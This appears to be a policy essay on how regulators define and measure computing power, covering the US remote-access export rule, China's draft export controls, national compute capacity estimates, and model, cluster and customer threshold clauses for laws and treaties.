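The rule's introduction refers to significant volumes of "compute", "computing power" and "compute power", apparently with one meaning. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP, which is a combined speed, although all three phrases sound like amounts that a customer uses up. Read literally, the rule covers a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that rents 700 for a year, although the second could do about 1,500 times as much computation.

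BIS says the rule concerns computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced models. The figure of 12 million is plausible for running them but low for training them by the standards of other US rules. The roughly 760 H100s needed to reach it have a combined 16-bit peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. At 40 per cent of that peak, they would take about 13 months to carry out 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶.

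The threshold counts linked data centres together, meaning those that share resources and balance their work as a single system, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The 2023 order counted only machines in one data centre. Whether customers count together is less clear, because the introduction refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese firms that rent 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if they were counted together.

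The rule may not cover data centres in the United States. A company that rents chips in its Virginia data centre to a Chinese customer has not exported them. Nor has it made an in-country transfer, which US export regulations define as a transfer within a foreign country. The summary of the rule accordingly refers to overseas data centres.

### Controlling the chip and controlling its use

A control on hardware applies mainly when somebody ships a product whose speed anyone can look up. A control on use has to apply for as long as the chip works, and it depends on facts that can change from week to week, such as who the customer is and what they are computing.

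Applying the November rule requires knowing both a cluster's processing power and its use. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. A cluster of 5,000 H100s is therefore exempt while a Chinese company uses it to pick videos, but needs a licence once the company uses it to train a chatbot, even though its TPP is 79 million in both cases. The data centre can tell the two uses apart only by believing its customer or monitoring the work.

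Ansari points out that the earlier chip controls depended on somebody being able, after a sale, to check the end use, notice chips being diverted through third countries, and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips or renting stronger ones. The controls themselves provided none of these abilities. BIS now relies partly on geography. Because of the risk of diversion, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.

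Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are open to dispute. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change.

### Checking who the customer is

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers. The proposal was based on two executive orders and had not been finalized when President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The other, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, set no threshold for the amount of computation.

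Congress has tried to deal with rental more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to a product as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needed the Senate's approval. It had evidently not become law by June, when two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act and still described renting as a loophole. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The newer bill is milder and would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

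In the meantime, customer checks have been introduced as conditions on chip exports. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the January 2026 rule for China requires an exporter to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or seven other countries. The November rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. These duties apply only where controlled chips are supplied, so a cloud company that buys none does not have them, although it would have had them under the 2024 proposal.

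Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would go beyond identity checks. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. That would measure an amount, so providers would notice the company with 700 chips for a year, though not one that split the work among several providers.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, and presents the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States. The commerce ministry calls the draft routine management of the technology trade, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export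 Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The catalogue lists technologies, so an entry for computing clusters presumably concerns the knowledge needed to build or operate one, and has no obvious need for a score like TPP. The same is true of chips. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, mentions methods for designing AI chips whose circuits lie side by side on a shared base or in stacked layers. American controls also cover know-how, but they identify it mainly by the performance of the chip it relates to.

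The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but exempts foreigners who use the model through a website or a programming interface, which lets their own software send it requests. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between transferring technology and providing access, and adds that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared. BIS drew much the same line for cloud computing in 2009 and narrowed it a month after China's proposal.

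The exemption is for people who use a model, which consumes inference compute on the provider's machines but doesn't teach them how the model or the cluster works. A foreign company that rents a Chinese cluster to train its own model is buying computing capacity, and no restricted model is involved. If the entry for clusters covers only know-how, that company would need no exemption unless the operator also taught it how to run the cluster. The American rule, by contrast, might cover people who only use a model, because it applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A Chinese company that sends millions of questions to a chatbot running in Malaysia arguably has indirect access to the chips that process them.

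## What do governments mean by national computing capacity?

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uses computing capacity that is outside China and belongs to someone else. A government writing an export rule has to decide whether such capacity counts as China's. Any government that wants to know how much capacity its own country has, or how much its spending has added, has to answer a similar question.

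Few governments could say what they meant by national computing capacity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, spent a year consulting experts and found no standard definition of "AI compute", although the experts understood its core elements well enough. According to the OECD's report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), no country had enough data on its AI computing capacity or a targeted plan for it.

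### Definitions for planning and investment

The OECD therefore wrote its own definitions. "Compute" by itself means general-purpose computing. "AI compute" means "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI work efficiently. "National AI compute capacity" means all the resources that can support the development and use of AI towards a country's policy goals.

The definition of national capacity is much wider than the definition of AI compute. Read literally, it could include engineers and power stations. What counts also depends on the government's policy goal. If a foreign company runs a chatbot on a cluster in the country, the cluster may count when the goal is to attract investment but not when it is to help local researchers.

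Counting software as part of AI compute makes national capacity harder to add up. Two countries with the same chips but different software would have different amounts of AI compute, and the OECD's experts could not find a unit for measuring the difference. They regard operations per second as a useful but incomplete measure.

Much hardware also does both AI and other work. The blueprint cites a study in which machine learning accounted for less than 15 per cent of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021. If energy use is a fair guide to capacity, counting all of Google's machines as AI capacity in those years would have overstated its AI capacity more than sixfold.

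An earlier OECD post, *Measuring compute capacity*, says that AI compute capacity has no widely used definition. It lists processors, memory, networking and software as components, and includes both large data centres and data-science laptops. The post distinguishes "scaling up", which means buying a few large systems to train the most complex models, from "scaling out", which means buying many small ones so that more people have access. Thailand and Indonesia, for example, have scaled out by placing small clusters in several universities. A hundred clusters of 100 chips have the same combined speed as one cluster of 10,000, but they cannot do the same training run, so a national total does not show which policy a country has chosen.

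The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, includes storing, processing and transferring data in its definition of compute. Britain's Future of Compute review, which an independent panel delivered to the government in 2023, also includes memory, storage and networking, but only in systems assembled at scale for tasks beyond everyday computers. A student's laptop is therefore part of national capacity for the OECD but not for the British panel, so a programme that gave laptops to 50,000 students would increase capacity only under the OECD's definition.

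The British government's 2025 Compute Roadmap focuses more on targets than on definitions, and it measures capacity in two units. It sets a target of 420 "AI exaFLOPs" by 2030 for the public clusters that serve researchers, and it forecasts that the country as a whole will need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suited to AI.

The "AI" in "AI exaFLOPs" indicates that the calculations use short numbers, but not how many bits each number has. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest British research cluster, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with the same peak speeds as the H100 and an advertised AI performance of about 21 exaFLOP/s. The chips can reach that figure only with 8-bit numbers and the extra doubling from sparsity. The target of 420 is twenty times as high, so it probably uses the same generous count, which would make it equivalent to about 106,000 H100s.

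Six gigawatts would power about 4 million H100s at the ratio of chips to electricity in xAI's Colossus. "Britain's computing capacity in 2030" could therefore refer to either of two official figures, one for a public service for researchers and the other for all the country's data centres. The two figures differ by a factor of almost forty.

The European Union measures computing capacity by counting chips. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 describes AI gigafactories as very large facilities for developing and training the most complex models, with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Chips are easy to count on delivery, but the computing power that a given number represents changes with each generation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in capacity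 to 2 million H100s. A gigafactory with 100,000 of those chips would have two and a half times the processing speed of one with 100,000 H100s.

The same plan announced the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres also serve online shops and payroll systems, so the EU could meet this goal without adding any AI chips.

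### What *suanli* includes

Chinese policy documents use the word *suanli* (算力), made up of the characters for "calculate" and "power". Translators usually write "computing power".

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other government bodies published an action plan for computing infrastructure. It defines *suanli* as a new kind of productive force that combines the abilities to calculate information, carry data over networks and store data. This definition, like the Tony Blair Institute's, includes networks and storage, so it is much broader than processing speed.

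English translations obscure this. The plan has a separate term, *jisuanli* (计算力), for the calculating part, but that is also translated as "computing power". In English, computing power then appears to consist of computing power, network capacity and storage.

The plan's targets are narrower than its definition. For 2025, it set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s for calculation, with 35 per cent of that in "intelligent" computing (capacity suited to AI), and a separate target of more than 1,800 exabytes for storage. A newspaper that reports the first target as China's planned "computing power" translates the term correctly but omits two of the three things the ministry means by it.

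Official Chinese totals from this period generally count 32-bit operations. More recent figures for intelligent computing often count 16-bit operations, so even two Chinese figures may not be comparable. The next table shows how many H100s would be needed to meet the Chinese and British targets in each format.

| Number format | H100s for 300 exaFLOP/s | H100s for 420 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.5 million | 6.3 million |
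| 16-bit, without sparsity | 303,000 | 424,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 152,000 | 212,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 76,000 | 106,000 |

China's target for 2025 is about forty times larger than Britain's for 2030 if the top of the left-hand column is compared with the bottom of the right-hand one, which is closer to the correct comparison. Comparing the targets as stated would wrongly suggest that British researchers were going to have more computing power in 2030 than the whole of China planned to have in 2025.

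Converting China's whole 300 exaFLOP/s into H100s greatly exaggerates what the country could do with AI, because much of that total consists of ordinary servers, and a general-purpose processor gains far less from short numbers than an H100 does. The intelligent part, 105 exaFLOP/s, is a better starting point. It would come to about 1,550 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic if every chip gained as much from short numbers as an H100 does, but China has a mixture of chips that gain by different amounts, so no single factor converts the total.

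American estimates cause the opposite problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Those figures imply about a million H100-equivalents for China. At the H100's 8-bit speed, a million chips have a peak of about 2,000 exaFLOP/s. This is more than six times the ministry's target for the same year, even though the target includes ordinary servers and the estimate covers only AI chips. Both figures could be right, because the target is based on 32-bit speed. The gap between them would come almost entirely from that difference in precision, so a minister could not subtract one from the other to find China's "hidden" capacity.

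Some Chinese capacity is still hidden. The US Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in its chart of AI clusters are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Adding the median would raise China's recorded share from 5 to about 8 per cent. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI capacity.

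### How the OECD locates cloud capacity

Governments could compare countries by adding up the speeds of all the machines in each one, but few owners publish those speeds. *The geography of AI compute* describes an easier method that the OECD has developed. Researchers use the public websites of nine large cloud providers to count their "cloud regions", the locations where a customer can choose to have a job run. For each region, they record which types of AI chip the provider offers. Some types are suitable for training large models and others only for running them, so the researchers can sort countries by what a customer could do there.

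A 2023 pilot study covered six providers and found 187 public cloud regions in 39 economies. Of the OECD's 38 members, 13 had regions with chips suitable for training advanced models, four had chips suitable only for running models, and 21 had no public cloud capacity for AI.

Anyone can easily check the results by looking at the same websites. The nine providers also receive more than 70 per cent of the world's spending on public cloud services. But the method records only whether a type of chip is available, not how many there are. A region with 200 H100s looks the same as one with 200,000, and a country can multiply its capacity tenfold without changing its entry.

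The map also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus, which xAI built for its own models, and government clusters such as Isambard-AI. A country could have one of the world's largest clusters and still be among the 21 countries with nothing. The OECD chose public clouds partly because smaller companies and universities can use them. The omission is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes the map unsuitable for deciding which countries could train a frontier model.

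People in a country that is blank on the map can still rent chips in another country. The OECD gives three reasons to care about location: nearby machines respond faster, data centres bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its own rules on machines in its territory. The last reason is the strongest for regulators, but a student who needs a few hours of training time may not notice where the chips are.

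### Why growth estimates differ

Two Epoch AI estimates from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on how fast the world's capacity is growing. One is a factor of 2.5 a year and the other is 4.6.

The smaller figure describes new capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You adds up the processing speeds of the AI chips sold in each quarter and compares the total with those of earlier quarters. These quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

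The title could easily be read as a statement about the total rather than annual additions. The two can grow at different rates. If a country installs 100,000 chips every year, its annual additions stay constant, but its total rises from 100,000 in the first year to 200,000 in the second and 300,000 in the third.

The larger figure does describe a total, and it uses a different measure of what a chip can do. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to all AI chips sold to date to estimate how much work they could do running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Measured by 8-bit processing speed alone, the chips'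 capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The figure of 2.6 measures growth in a total, as 4.6 does, yet it is almost the same as the growth in quarterly additions. This is expected, because if additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total ends up growing at that rate too. The large gap between 2.6 and 4.6 comes from the difference in what is measured. For each unit of 8-bit speed, the average chip in the total could do about 77 per cent more agent work than a year earlier, since newer chips have better memory and faster connections.

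Estimates of a single country's computing capacity can vary greatly depending on how its chips are measured. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the American export limits of 2023, has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing speed but 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth. A Chinese company with 100,000 H20s therefore has the equivalent of about 15,000 H100s by processing speed and 119,000 by memory bandwidth. The lower figure is closer to the truth for training, and the true figure for running a chatbot is probably somewhere between the two.

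In an older description of its data, Epoch AI estimates that "total available computing capacity" has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is higher than the 2.6-fold rate at least partly because the period includes the surge of 2023.

| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Processing speed of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.6-fold | Total 8-bit processing speed of chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 |
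| 3.3-fold | Total computing capacity | Since 2022 |
| 4.6-fold | Total capacity to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 |

All four estimates rely on sales, and buyers may not yet have installed their chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that installing delivered chips and bringing them online can take additional time, so calling this capacity "available" is slightly generous. The data also concentrate on the largest chip designers. The 4.6 figure is how many agents the chips could run, and the number actually running depends on demand.

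A government that wants to keep its share of the world's capacity has to choose one of these rates as its target. Suppose it triples its processing speed in a year. Its share has grown if the target is 2.6, but if it used chips whose memory is no better than last year's, its share of the capacity to run agents has fallen by about a third.

### Located in a country, owned by its firms or open to its users

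"Sovereign compute" has become a common phrase in national AI plans. It suggests capacity that a country controls, but it can mean capacity located in the country, owned by its companies or government, or available to its people. The OECD's blueprint leaves each government to decide whether to call a machine domestic if a foreign company owns it or if it is in another country. Shared European supercomputers make that decision harder because several countries pay for the same machine.

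In their *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but only one activity takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are on Vietnamese territory. Liu and Turobov add that hosting either the headquarters or the work does not by itself give a government control.

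Suppose a middle-sized country has the following capacity, in H100s:

- An American cloud company runs 60,000 in the capital. It has reserved 50,000 for one American AI developer and rents the rest to local customers.
- The national telecoms company owns 8,000 at home, which it rents to local customers, and 12,000 in a neighbouring country, which it rents to customers there.
- The country's companies and universities rent 15,000 from data centres abroad.

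The country has 68,000 H100s on its territory. Its domestic company owns 20,000, and its people can use 33,000. A minister could truthfully call any of these figures the national capacity.

Policies also affect the three numbers differently. A tax break that attracts another American data centre, with 30,000 chips for the same developer, raises the first number to 98,000 and does not change the others. Vouchers for renting chips abroad raise only the third. If a foreign investor buys the telecoms company, the second falls to zero, even though the chips stay where they are and customers keep their access.

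Estimates of the American and Chinese shares of world capacity differ in much the same way. Pilz and colleagues sort AI supercomputers by country, but their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarises a newer estimate, which uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up. The estimate of chip owners groups chips by company.

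| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, imports | AI computing capacity by destination since 2022 | 72% | About 10%, including chips made in China |
| Epoch AI, owners | AI computing capacity by owner, end of 2025 | More than 70% for the five largest companies alone | Just over 5% |

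The American share hardly changes, because American companies own most of the chips in the United States. China's share falls by two-thirds from the top of the table to the bottom. The rows also differ in method and date, so the distinction between location and ownership can explain only part of this fall. None of the three rows measures access. The ownership estimate, for example, leaves out the cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 is meant to limit.

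Access to computing capacity can matter more than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the recorded holdings of all Chinese companies combined. OpenAI owned very little of this hardware and rented the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It would therefore barely appear in a table of owners, despite being one of the world's largest users of computing capacity.

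Rented capacity is less secure, though. A provider can raise its price or give the chips to another customer when the contract ends, and a foreign government can forbid the rental, as has just happened to Chinese companies. This is the usual argument for sovereign compute defined by ownership or location. Location gives a government legal power over the building but does not oblige the owner to serve local users. Ownership by a domestic company does not guarantee local service either. The telecoms company, for example, has 12,000 chips abroad.

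Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024 with up to C$2 billion, funds computing capacity in all three senses. Some of the money goes to public supercomputers, which the country will own and house. Some supports private data centres in Canada. A smaller fund helps Canadian companies pay for computing time, including on foreign cloud services, which it subsidises at a lower rate. A Toronto start-up could therefore use the strategy's money to rent American-owned chips in Virginia. This is a defensible way to give Canadians access, but those chips would not count as capacity located in Canada or owned by Canadians.

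## How can a rule say which meaning it intends?

Suppose a legislature adopts this clause: "Any entity with access to computing power above 10²⁶ must report." The number has no unit, so it could be a speed or an amount. If it is a speed in operations per second, no one would have to report, since a machine that fast would need around 100 billion H100 chips. If it is an amount, the clause may apply to anybody with a cloud account, because "access" covers computing that someone could do but hasn't done, and the clause sets no time limit. As with national capacity, access can also include chips that somebody else owns in another country.

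*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working-group report that led to SB 53, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a value, and whoever is above the value comes under closer scrutiny. The invented clause has a value but no clear quantity. The report recommends choosing the quantity according to the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare small firms might count employees, while one worried about misuse might look at how a model performs in tests.

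### The choices, in order

A drafter should first decide what the rule regulates, because this limits the later choices. A rule about chips has to use speed, which a chip has as soon as it leaves the factory, while a rule about finished models has to use the total computation used to train them. A limit on a customer's total needs a period, such as a year, because the total keeps growing for as long as the customer rents chips. A developer has no speed or total of its own, so the rule has to tie it to something that does, such as a model it has trained.

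Companies can also divide the training of a model between them. Under California's SB 53, two companies that train a model one after the other may both fall outside the law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would close part of this gap. It would not help if the second company simply downloaded the first one's model.

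The next choice is between an amount and a rate. Writing out "operations" or "operations per second" is the safest way to show which is meant, since readers take "power" and "capacity" in either sense.

A rule needs to treat number formats differently for an amount than for a rate. For an amount, a drafter can count all operations equally, but should specify that operations on whole numbers count and that a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations. For a rate, the drafter has to name a format and say whether the figure includes sparsity. Proposals also differ on whether to count multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues would count them, because the hardware carries them out even if the model could in theory do without them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on parameters that are not zero. If half of a model's parameters are zero and the chips do not skip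 them, the second method gives roughly half the total of the first.

The choice of activities to count can make a larger difference. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything they spend in developing the final system, including abandoned versions and the training of any larger "teacher" model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the training of R1.

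Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 3 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on its outputs. Casper and colleagues would count 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations for the smaller model. Erben and colleagues would count 3 × 10²⁵ plus, at most, the operations used to run the teacher. If another organisation had openly published the teacher, Casper and colleagues would also leave out the operations used to train it, because they exempt existing open resources. Developers could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model to lower their count, so it might not cover anything the developer released in the six months or so before the project began.

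Researchers also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions for training because safety techniques can also make a model more capable. Counting all training is probably the better rule because the regulator would not have to judge a developer's motives. Both groups would leave out safety tests, which do not change a model's parameters.

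A rule also has to say when to measure. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer knows progressively more about its total, from planning the hardware three to twelve months before training to the end of the run. They prefer the point at which the developer commits its resources to the main run, when the plan is firm but most of the money is still unspent. Different passages of their study put this point anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training starts. A statute would therefore do better to specify the event than a number of weeks.

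The drafter also has to decide who measures compute. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them, citing experience with an earlier AI rule in New York. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can check. The developer would state each activity's purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. An auditor who disagreed with one item could correct it without recalculating everything else.

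Developers will have to estimate some items. A developer that buys answers from another company's closed model cannot count the operations behind them and may have to infer the number from the price. The rule should state the permitted error and explain what happens close to the threshold. The EU allows estimates to be off by 30 per cent. With that margin and a threshold of 10²⁶, an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ could mean a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The legislature can apply the threshold to the estimate itself or require a report from anyone whose margin of error includes the threshold.

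The last choice is how the threshold changes over time. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024. Over much the same period, better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If both trends continued for two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise to about 2 × 10²⁷ to keep covering only the largest models, but fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the same capabilities. These numbers differ by a factor of more than 100, so a regulator told only to "keep the threshold up to date" would have very little guidance.

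Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months, and Erben and colleagues suggest every six. Large training runs can last that long, so the rule should also specify whether a new threshold applies to runs that have already started.

### Three clauses in place of one

The clause about "access to computing power" could be an attempt to regulate models, clusters or cloud customers. Each aim needs its own wording. For models, the clause might read:

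> A developer that expects to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must notify the agency before it starts the main training run. If it learns only after starting that it will exceed this number, it must notify the agency within two weeks of learning this. The total includes all later training and the generation of non-public training data, whether the developer does this work or pays somebody else to do it. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, whatever the type or length of the numbers.

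For clusters:

> The operator of a cluster must notify the agency within 30 days after the cluster's peak speed reaches 10²⁰ operations per second. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, added up over all installed AI chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, wherever they are.

For customers:

> A company that rents out AI chips must report any customer that it has supplied, in any 12-month period, with enough chip time for 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

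The next table applies them to four cases, assuming that no provider listed has a cluster large enough for the second clause to apply.

| Case | Model clause | Cluster clause | Customer clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 rented H100s, which takes about 320 days | The developer notifies | Nobody | The provider reports the developer |
| A company runs a chatbot on its own cluster of 120,000 H100s | Nobody | The company notifies | Nobody |
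| A shop rents 5,000 H100s all year to run its customer service | Nobody | Nobody | The provider reports the shop |
| A university rents 500 H100s for a month | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Precise wording makes some cases look arbitrary. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is 1 per cent below the limit, and its operator would have to add about 1,100 chips to reach it. The network figure is arbitrary too, but a vaguer phrase, such as "able to train one model together", would be worse. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so half the world's chips could count as one cluster under that phrase.

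The customer clause covers the shop because it counts the computing the chips could have done, regardless of what they did. The provider does not have to find out what the customer was computing, which is also true of the simplest compute accounting in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The limit is the 28 million H100-hours calculated earlier, equivalent to renting about 3,200 chips for a year. A developer whose run needs 69 million chip-hours would have to split it among at least three providers to stay below the limit at each.

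The model clause still needs a sentence on developers that start from somebody else's model. Casper and colleagues leave that question to regulators.

### Draft treaties with separate limits

Some proposals for international agreements already distinguish between the meanings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight such proposals and finds that four set thresholds (Al Ramiah and colleagues; Scher and colleagues; Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre). The survey lists limits on total training, on post-training (improvements to a model that already exists) and on processing speed. It also distinguishes activities that a treaty would ban from those it would license or monitor.

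| Proposal | Training, in operations | Post-training, in operations | Speed, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁵ | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ | Ban above 10²³ | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | Licence if the change makes the model more capable | Licence above 10¹⁷, ban above 10¹⁹ |
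| Aguirre | Licence above 10²⁵, ban above 10²⁷ | None | Licence above 10¹⁸, ban above 10²⁰ |

Miotti et al. and Aguirre propose the same limits on training, but Miotti et al.'s speed limits are ten times lower. Dividing the training limit by the speed limit gives the shortest time in which a single cluster could reach the training limit. For both of Aguirre's pairs of limits this is 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, which is a realistic length for a training run. For Miotti et al. it is 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years. A developer that obeyed their speed limit would hardly ever reach the training limit with a single cluster, so the speed limit would be the main constraint.

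The separate limit on post-training covers a developer that takes a large existing model and improves it with little additional computation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, adding 2 × 10²³ operations to such a model would break the treaty, but a new model trained with the same number would only be monitored.

One of the entries for speed, "16 H100s", is a number of chips. This is easy to picture, but the treaty would also have to say how to convert other chips into H100s. Sixteen H100s equal about 107 of Nvidia's H20s by TPP, the US export-control score, but only about 13 by memory bandwidth.

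### Whether anyone can check the number

A limit of 16 H100s is clear, but an inspector would struggle to find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 H100s looks much like a building with commercial air conditioning, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The ban on speeds above 10¹⁹ operations per second therefore starts near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, but the licence requirement starts at 10¹⁷, which a facility in a single container can reach. Even a site with tens of thousands of chips might go unnoticed if its operator tries to hide it.

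This matters for drafting because some clauses are easier to check than others. Ansari's hardware study of April 2026 rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to practical use. It rates two as ready now: cloud billing records, which the customer clause relies on, and physical inspections, which would suit the cluster clause. The model clause is the hardest to check independently, because tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model both still need research. A chip such as the H100 can already attest to some of its own work, but not yet as part of a large cluster.

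A legislature can still use the model clause if it admits that the figure comes from the developer and gives auditors access to the records. For ordinary companies, Ansari thinks it is enough if evading a rule costs more than obeying it. A treaty between rival states would need hardware that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

Splitting a large job into smaller ones makes a rule harder to check as well as harder to word. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have passed for 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. A clause can require providers to add related jobs together, but a provider cannot include jobs it does not know about.

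### What better wording cannot repair

Ansari also relays a list of four ways to avoid a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a model below the threshold, transfer abilities from a larger model, enlarge a model after its first training, or let the model compute for longer when it answers. A carefully worded rule can cover most of the first three by including the compute used for later training, for the larger model and for earlier versions. The fourth happens after training, so no definition of training compute will cover it.

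In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, object more broadly that distillation and more efficient architectures let developers build equally risky models with fewer operations. Counting the teacher model's operations as well would address distillation, but not architectures. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For two models of the same size, that saving could reduce a total of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to below 10²⁶. A more careful count would not change this, because the second model would still have used fewer operations.

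Sara Hooker made a similar case in 2024, when few such laws existed. Hooker called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in words that Ansari quotes, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. One of Hooker's concerns was which operations to count in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues settle this question of definition by counting only the active parameters, but Hooker's concern about computation at inference is still valid.

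Pistillo and colleagues reply, as Heim and Koessler do, that a threshold is only a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This is a good answer when the threshold catches harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It is weaker when the threshold misses dangerous ones, which are never tested unless the regulator has another way to include them, as the European Commission does. The answer suits a duty to report or test models above the threshold, but it cannot justify the bans in the draft treaties, because no further test follows.

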